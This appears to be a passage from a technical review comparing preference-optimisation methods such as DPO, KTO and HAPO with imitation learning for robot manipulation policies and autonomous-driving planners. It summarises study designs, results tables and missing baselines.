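GRAPE also learned from extra attempts that the SFT baseline never used. Zhang and colleagues did not try SFT on the successful attempts alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from contrasting successes with failures. They did not compare GRAPE with PPO or GRPO either.

One GRAPE test bears on Liu and colleagues' idea that the reward was too sparse. When GRAPE paired a random success with a random failure, its average success rate in simulation was 34.6%, compared with 43.1% when it used the full score to choose pairs and 29.5% for SFT. DPO therefore gained much less when the pairs reflected only which attempts had succeeded, which is close to the information Liu and colleagues used. This supports a sparse reward as part of the explanation for their poor result with DPO, but does not test the effect of the shift between recorded data and live execution.

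The scoring criteria can also change what the robot learns to prefer. On the real robot, the collision rate was 53% after SFT, 39% with a version of GRAPE aimed at completing tasks, and 30% with a version that put more weight on avoiding collisions.

### Learning from human interventions

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents HAPO, a method that doesn't need preference pairs. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into difficulty. HAPO labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, and the person's corrections and the policy's other actions as desirable. It then trains the policy with a loss adapted from KTO.

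HAPO also corrects for the way the loss treats neighbouring bins as unrelated tokens, even though they represent almost the same movement. Razin and colleagues described a similar weakness in language models, where the implicit reward can rank answers wrongly when only the wording changes. HAPO converts the tokens back into movements and measures how far apart they are. It then gives more weight to desirable actions that the policy gets badly wrong, and to undesirable actions close to what the policy would still do.

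Xia and colleagues tested several methods on three simulated assembly and stacking tasks. They changed the position of a part in one task, the background in another and the texture of the blocks in the third. The table shows average success rates in the original and changed scenes.

| Training | Original scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 39.3% | 21.3% |
| Imitating demonstrations and interactions | 30.7% | 22.7% |
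| DPO | 33.3% | 14.0% |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 35.3% | 19.3% |
| KTO | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| HAPO | 45.3% | 28.0% |

Both kinds of DPO made the policy worse, but this is weak evidence that DPO generalises badly. The training data included 20 trajectories from the changed scenes, so the experiment measures how well the policy adapts to scenes it was trained on. DPO also lowered the success rate by 6.0 points in the original scenes and 7.3 points in the changed ones, so most of the decline occurred even without a change of scene.

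The ordinary DPO baseline was also at a disadvantage because it never learned from the robot's real mistakes. Xia and colleagues made its rejected actions by adding random noise to the base policy's predictions. Trajectory-level DPO, which used real interventions, did better.

The results of trajectory-level DPO varied with the robot and the model. On a real robot that had to fit a square part onto a stick, it raised the success rate from 65% to 75% in familiar conditions, and from 25% to 40% when the stick was in a new position. It also helped with a new background and a new texture, although each real-robot success rate comes from only 20 trials. In simulation with a stronger base model, PI0-FAST, it lowered the success rate from 68% to 48% on one task and from 64% to 52% on another. HAPO outperformed the base policy in all of these tests.

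### Lowering the loss by getting worse

OpenVLA gives each action token a probability, but many newer policies do not. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start with random noise and gradually turn it into a sequence of movements. The exact probability of the result is hard to compute, so versions of DPO for these policies use the training error in its place. If ℓ(a) is the policy's error on action a and ℓ₀(a) is the reference policy's error, Wu and colleagues write the implicit reward as

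(β/2) · [ℓ₀(a) − ℓ(a)]

An error cannot fall below zero, but it can grow without limit. If the errors on the preferred and rejected actions both start at 0.1, reducing the error on the preferred action can widen the gap between them by at most 0.1, while raising the error on the rejected action to 10 widens it by 9.9.

Rho, Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in *PrefPI* (2026) when they applied DPO to diffusion policies. Training was unstable because the loss could fall when the error on rejected samples rose, without any improvement on preferred ones. They relate this to the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in language models. To get a usable baseline, they capped how much the rejected samples could contribute to the margin and penalised any increase beyond the cap.

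Wu and colleagues argue that DPO can make both actions in a pair less likely and lead to implausible movements far from either. Their remedy adds a term for each of the two actions:

−½ [log σ(r(a)) + log σ(−r(a))]

The extra term for an action a is lowest when its implicit reward r(a) is zero. Implicit rewards of −2 for the preferred action and −6 for the rejected one give a margin of 4, as do +2 and −2, so the DPO loss is 0.018 in both cases. With the extra terms, the total is 4.15 for the first pair but only 2.27 for the second. The combined loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.5, so it has a finite target margin, as IPO does.

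FlowPRO combines this loss with an SFT term. It had the highest success rate on four real-robot tasks that required two arms, ahead of trajectory-level DPO and three other methods. Because FlowPRO also used preferences for individual states, the comparison with trajectory-level DPO does not isolate the effect of the loss.

### Steering a robot beyond its usual behaviour

Rho and colleagues wanted to move policies towards behaviour that they almost never showed at first, such as lifting an object much higher on its way to a plate. This is a deliberate response shift, with the surroundings unchanged. Their method, PrefPI, collects a batch of attempts and asks a user to select the best. It trains the policy to imitate both the selected attempts and a wider set of successful ones. If p⁺ and p are the two resulting distributions, the next policy is approximately proportional to

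p(ζ) · [p⁺(ζ) / p(ζ)]^w

With w = 1, the policy imitates the selected attempts. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes them from the rest, so the policy can go beyond anything in the batch. Rho and colleagues used w = 5 with PI0.5, a flow-matching VLA model. On a real robot, three rounds of 50 attempts raised an object's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres.

In a comparison on three simulated tasks, PrefPI and DPO received the same number of preference labels and fresh attempts in every round. DPO moved the policy in the preferred direction, but always less than PrefPI did. Another baseline trained an explicit reward model and then used a form of PPO. It moved the policy further than PrefPI on one task but made no meaningful progress on another, despite using about twice as many attempts. An explicit reward model was therefore not a reliable solution either.

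When the only goal was to raise the success rate of half-trained policies, PrefPI and plain imitation of successful attempts did best overall, ahead of DPO. GRAPE's experiments did not include imitation of successful attempts as a baseline, and this result suggests that it could have been a strong one.

The variety of the original demonstrations also mattered. Rho and colleagues trained two versions of PI0.5 on demonstrations of lifting a bowl to an average height of 15 centimetres. In one set the heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres, and in the other from 14 to 16. With PrefPI, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 centimetres and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The other reached about 20 centimetres, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

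### The missing comparison

A robot can learn to recover from disturbances even when it is trained on a fixed dataset. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) splits recorded attempts into stages wherever the gripper opens or closes, and rewards progress towards the end of each stage. It then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. Average success under seven kinds of disturbance rose from 76.7% with SFT to 81.8%. When the gripper did the opposite of what the policy commanded, success rose from 76.8% to 87.7%. The study does not include a DPO baseline, but its results suggest that the lack of step-by-step feedback may limit trajectory-level DPO as much as the fixed dataset does.

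Models trained with SFT can also do much worse in new settings. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to train the robot model PI0.5 to follow preferences such as picking up a mug by its handle. The model's preference score, which credits an attempt only if the task succeeds, fell from 82% in familiar layouts to 28% in new ones. Much of this drop came from failing at the task, as the success rate fell from 85% to 37%.

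Robot experiments have directly shown two of the failures known from language models. DPO's loss can fall while the policy only gets worse at reproducing rejected outputs, and DPO can leave a policy worse than its reference policy. The claim that DPO fails because recorded data differ from live execution is still an inference. To test it, researchers would need to train the same starting policy with DPO, with PPO and by imitating successful attempts, give each method the same information about which attempts were better, and compare the results in both familiar and new scenes. Another DPO run, with new preference pairs collected in every round, would show how much of any shortfall came from the fixed data.

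## Evidence from autonomous driving

A car's steering and braking change what its cameras record next, so a planner's small errors can compound, as a robot arm's do. Running a half-trained planner in real traffic would be dangerous, so most studies use recorded drives or simulators.

The planners in these studies output a trajectory, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Developers usually begin with imitation learning, the equivalent of SFT, which trains the planner to stay close to what a human driver did. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trajectory can be close to the human's and still be unsafe. Stopping two metres short of where the human driver stopped is usually safe, but stopping two metres beyond it could mean hitting the car in front. A typical imitation loss penalises both errors equally, while a preference pair can mark the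 first as better.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, group methods for refining an imitation-trained planner into four families. Distillation trains the planner to copy a stronger teacher. Preference methods, including DPO, learn from comparisons between trajectories. Reinforcement learning gives each sampled trajectory a numerical reward, and test-time refinement leaves the planner unchanged and selects among its proposals. Different families can use the same feedback. For example, a simulator's score can serve as a reward or determine which of two trajectories is preferred.

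### Where the preferences come from

Human ratings are the most direct source of preferences, but they take a long time to collect. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, asked five people to compare 500 pairs of traffic simulations. A comparison took 0.7 seconds on average with one road user in the scene and 42.1 seconds with 80. Tian and Goel estimate that one person would need about 633 days to label the data for their main experiment. Rated datasets therefore tend to cover few trajectories per scene. The Waymo Open End-to-End Driving Dataset has three per scene, each with a score from 0 to 10.

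A simulator can score thousands. The NAVSIM benchmark uses the formula

score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

where N measures avoidance of at-fault collisions, D staying on the drivable area, P progress, T the time left before a possible collision, and C comfort. A trajectory with 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else scores 0.92, but the score falls to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. Pairs built from such a score inherit its blind spots. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a car yields at the right moment. The other traffic in NAVSIM's first version also doesn't react, so the score may punish a merge that a real driver would have made room for.

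*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge. Gemini received camera images, the car's speed and route, and overhead drawings of 12 trajectories from the planner, and chose one as the best. That trajectory was then paired with each of the other 11 and labelled as preferred. By human ratings, Gemini's picks were only slightly better than the planner's most probable trajectories, at 7.30 against 7.23. A bad pick can also mislabel several pairs at once, and these errors are less likely to cancel out than independent ones.

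Developers can rank trajectories by how close they are to the recorded drive, which requires no new labels. This assumes that the recorded driver made the only good choice. If the driver waited at a junction where pulling out would have been just as safe, every trajectory that pulls out ranks low.

Treating the recording itself as the preferred output causes a different problem, which is that smoothness helps to reveal the label. Recorded paths are mostly smooth, and generated ones often are not. Tian and Goel trained a classifier to tell recorded traffic from generated, then used it to rank generated scenes. It gave a smooth scene with unrealistic behaviour a 0.88 probability of being recorded, and a more human-like scene with zigzag paths 0.19. Formatting can reveal the label in a similar way when one language model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected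 ones.

### Recorded drives and reacting traffic

In an open-loop test, the planner's output doesn't affect what it sees next, because every image was recorded from a car driven by a human. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and generates the next view from the car's new position, so errors can accumulate and the planner has to recover from them.

Yang and colleagues class the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop, because the planner plans only once and the traffic does not react to it. The second version adds follow-up views that depend on the first plan. Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA driving simulator, is fully closed-loop. An open-loop test cannot show whether a DPO-trained planner steers into situations that its preference data never covered.

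### Better ratings, less accurate trajectories

Xu and colleagues took a planner pretrained on a large internal dataset, fine-tuned it on 2,037 scenes from the Waymo dataset, and tested it on another 479. The planner received four seconds of driving and predicted the next five. Each scene has three human-rated trajectories. The planner's rater score depends on which of these its prediction matches, and its trajectory error is the prediction's average distance from the highest-rated one.

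| Training | Rater score | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and DPO on human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

DPO alone improved the rater score slightly but increased the trajectory error by 22%. Imitation improved both, and adding DPO to imitation improved both further. (The paper elsewhere gives the pretrained planner's error as 3.20 m. Its headline reduction of 10% starts from that figure, and starting from 3.11 m the reduction is 8%.)

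The result for DPO alone resembles a policy drifting away from good data while its preference measure improves. Gemini's choices do not obviously explain this, because they were closer to the top-rated human trajectory than the planner's own top choices (2.95 m against 3.19 m). Moving towards them should have reduced the error. But DPO may have pushed the planner past the preferred trajectories, as it did with the language model that learned to write too many headings. Likelihood displacement could also have moved probability to trajectories outside the preference pairs. Knowing how the preferred trajectories' probabilities changed would help to distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues do not report this.

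Imitation also used better data, namely human-rated trajectories from the new dataset. DPO on its own used only trajectories from a planner that had never trained on that dataset. Some of imitation's advantage may therefore come from the data rather than the loss.

The experiment used training and test scenes from the same dataset, and all the tests were open-loop. It therefore shows that DPO can make a planner less accurate on familiar kinds of scene, but it does not measure a generalisation gap.

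### Rejecting trajectories that only look human

Shang and colleagues' planner chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories, which they made by grouping similar human drives. In the first stage of training, it learns to match a target distribution over the whole list:

target probability ∝ s^0.1 × q

where s is a trajectory's similarity to the human driver's and q is its NAVSIM score. A trajectory with a score near zero gets almost no probability, however human it looks.

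The second stage is a form of on-policy DPO. For each scene, the planner samples 1,024 trajectories, and the one with the highest target probability becomes the preferred output. The rejected output is the trajectory closest to the human driver's among those that score below 0.3 on NAVSIM, so it looks human but is unsafe. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with β = 0.1, plus a KL penalty and the loss from the first stage.

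DPO raised the NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. When the rejected trajectory was the one with the lowest target probability, the score reached only 89.3, so more than half of the gain depended on how the rejected trajectories were chosen.

This design avoids much of the trouble with uncovered outputs because the planner cannot produce a trajectory outside the list, and the first-stage loss sets a target for every trajectory on it. The experiments did not test DPO without these safeguards, so they show that DPO can improve a planner that has them, but not that DPO alone would keep a planner close to good driving.

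*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that preference training alone is prone to instability and drift. Its planner combines KTO with a second loss based on the rewards of all candidate trajectories. This combination raised the planner's NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. The paper does not report a run with KTO alone, so its results do not test the warning.

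DriveDPO used the NAVSIM score both to help build its preference pairs and to evaluate the result, as Zephyr did with GPT-4. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot capture every risk. They also tested the planner on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, where it completed 30.62% of routes within the time limit and without a traffic violation, compared with 30.00% for the best of four other planners. They did not include a version without DPO in that test, so the result does not isolate DPO's effect.

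### Simulating other road users

Tian and Goel applied preference training to a model that simulates traffic instead of planning for one car. Given one second of a recorded scene, the model generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. It generated 64 continuations of each training scene. The 16 closest to the recording served as preferred outputs and the 16 furthest from it as rejected ones.

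Their measure of closeness describes each road user at each moment by five features: whether it has collided, its distance from the road's edge, its clearance from others, how sharply it steers or accelerates, and its speed. It then matches moments in the simulation with moments in the recording to minimise the total difference. It therefore penalises a car only lightly for braking slightly later than the recorded one. The more common displacement error compares positions at the same instant, so it penalises such a delay more heavily.

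The loss is a variant of trajectory-level DPO. If ℓₜ is the log-ratio for the action at step t, the margin is

α Σₜ γᵗ (ℓₜ⁺ − ℓₜ⁻)

where α plays the role of β and a γ below 1 makes early actions count for more. The table shows the results on a benchmark that measures how well 32 simulations account for what really happened. Higher realism is better, and lower displacement error is better.

| Training | Realism | Displacement error |
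|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Preferences ranked by the five features | 0.739 | 1.413 |
| Preferences ranked by displacement error | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Imitating the closest simulations by feature | 0.723 | 1.428 |
| Recording preferred to every simulation | 0.720 | 1.539 |

Ranking by displacement error reduced that error but made the traffic less realistic. The model learned what the ranking measured, which was not quite what its developers wanted. The five-feature ranking did better on the realism benchmark, but the benchmark also uses those features, so the comparison favours that ranking.

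Tian and Goel acknowledge that even this measure does not always track human preference and depends heavily on the choice of features. Using only the comfort feature lowered realism to 0.705, and using only progress lowered it to 0.710. However, these tests measured realism, not people's preferences between simulations.

The driving model also showed over-optimisation like that in language models. With an average of half a comparison per training scene, it moved away from the reference policy and became less realistic. More comparisons gave better results at the same KL divergence, but realism still fell once the policy had moved far enough. Likelihood displacement did not appear in the main run, where preferred simulations became more likely and rejected ones less likely.

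### From one simulated town to eight

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of a DPO-trained planner in new places. They started with LMDrive, a driving model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and collected 51,124 rankings in a single CARLA town. Each ranking placed an expert's action above two or three others, ordered by increasing risk. They extended the DPO loss from pairs to rankings and added an SFT term.

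They then drove 16 closed-loop routes in eight towns, five times each, including routes at night and in rain or fog. CARLA's driving score measures how much of a route the car completes, with deductions for infractions. The average score was 32.54 before preference training and 32.49 after it, each with a margin of error of about 3 points.

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to distribution shift, with gains in the training town offset by losses in the other seven. The overall averages cannot confirm this, because a planner that had barely changed in any town would produce the same result. Separate scores for the training town would help settle the question. The benchmark can at least detect large improvements, since more detailed text about nearby hazards raised the planner's score to 42.67 without preference training and 40.45 with it.

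High accuracy on new preference data does not guarantee that a model can write usable text. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026) trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists that ranked driving responses by the severity of their consequences. On 600 unseen lists, the model identified the best response 99.5% of the time, but almost every text it wrote degenerated into repeating the meaningless token "textt". Training had shifted the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected responses almost equally, so the shift had little effect on the ranking loss. This loss had no reference policy and averaged log-probabilities over tokens. Ordinary DPO produced a similar shift, but its text did not collapse. The experiment tested the model's text, not its driving.

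### The missing comparison with reinforcement learning

None of these studies trained the same planner with DPO and with reinforcement learning and then tested both versions in unseen cities, rare events or closed-loop traffic. The lack of such a test is not evidence that DPO would fail it.

Published scores are weak evidence for comparing preference optimisation with reinforcement learning, because the planners differ in much more than their training method. In Yang and colleagues' list of Bench2Drive results, DriveDPO has a driving score of 62.0, and TakeAD, which learns from preference pairs based on expert takeovers, has 71.4. Two planners trained with reinforcement learning, VDRive and CRAFT, have 66.3 and 75.8, so the scores of the two groups overlap.

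Reinforcement learning does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar hazards either. *LaViPlan* (Oh, 2025) used GRPO to train a planner on roadworks and tested it on images of other hazards, but did not include a DPO baseline. The test was open-loop and measured how often and how deeply the planned path crossed the boxes drawn around objects. The best mix of easy and hard training scenes gave a safety score of 0.64, against 0.60 for SFT. But the mix with the lowest error on roadworks scored only 0.45 on the new hazards, so choosing the mix by its roadworks error would have produced a less safe planner than SFT did.
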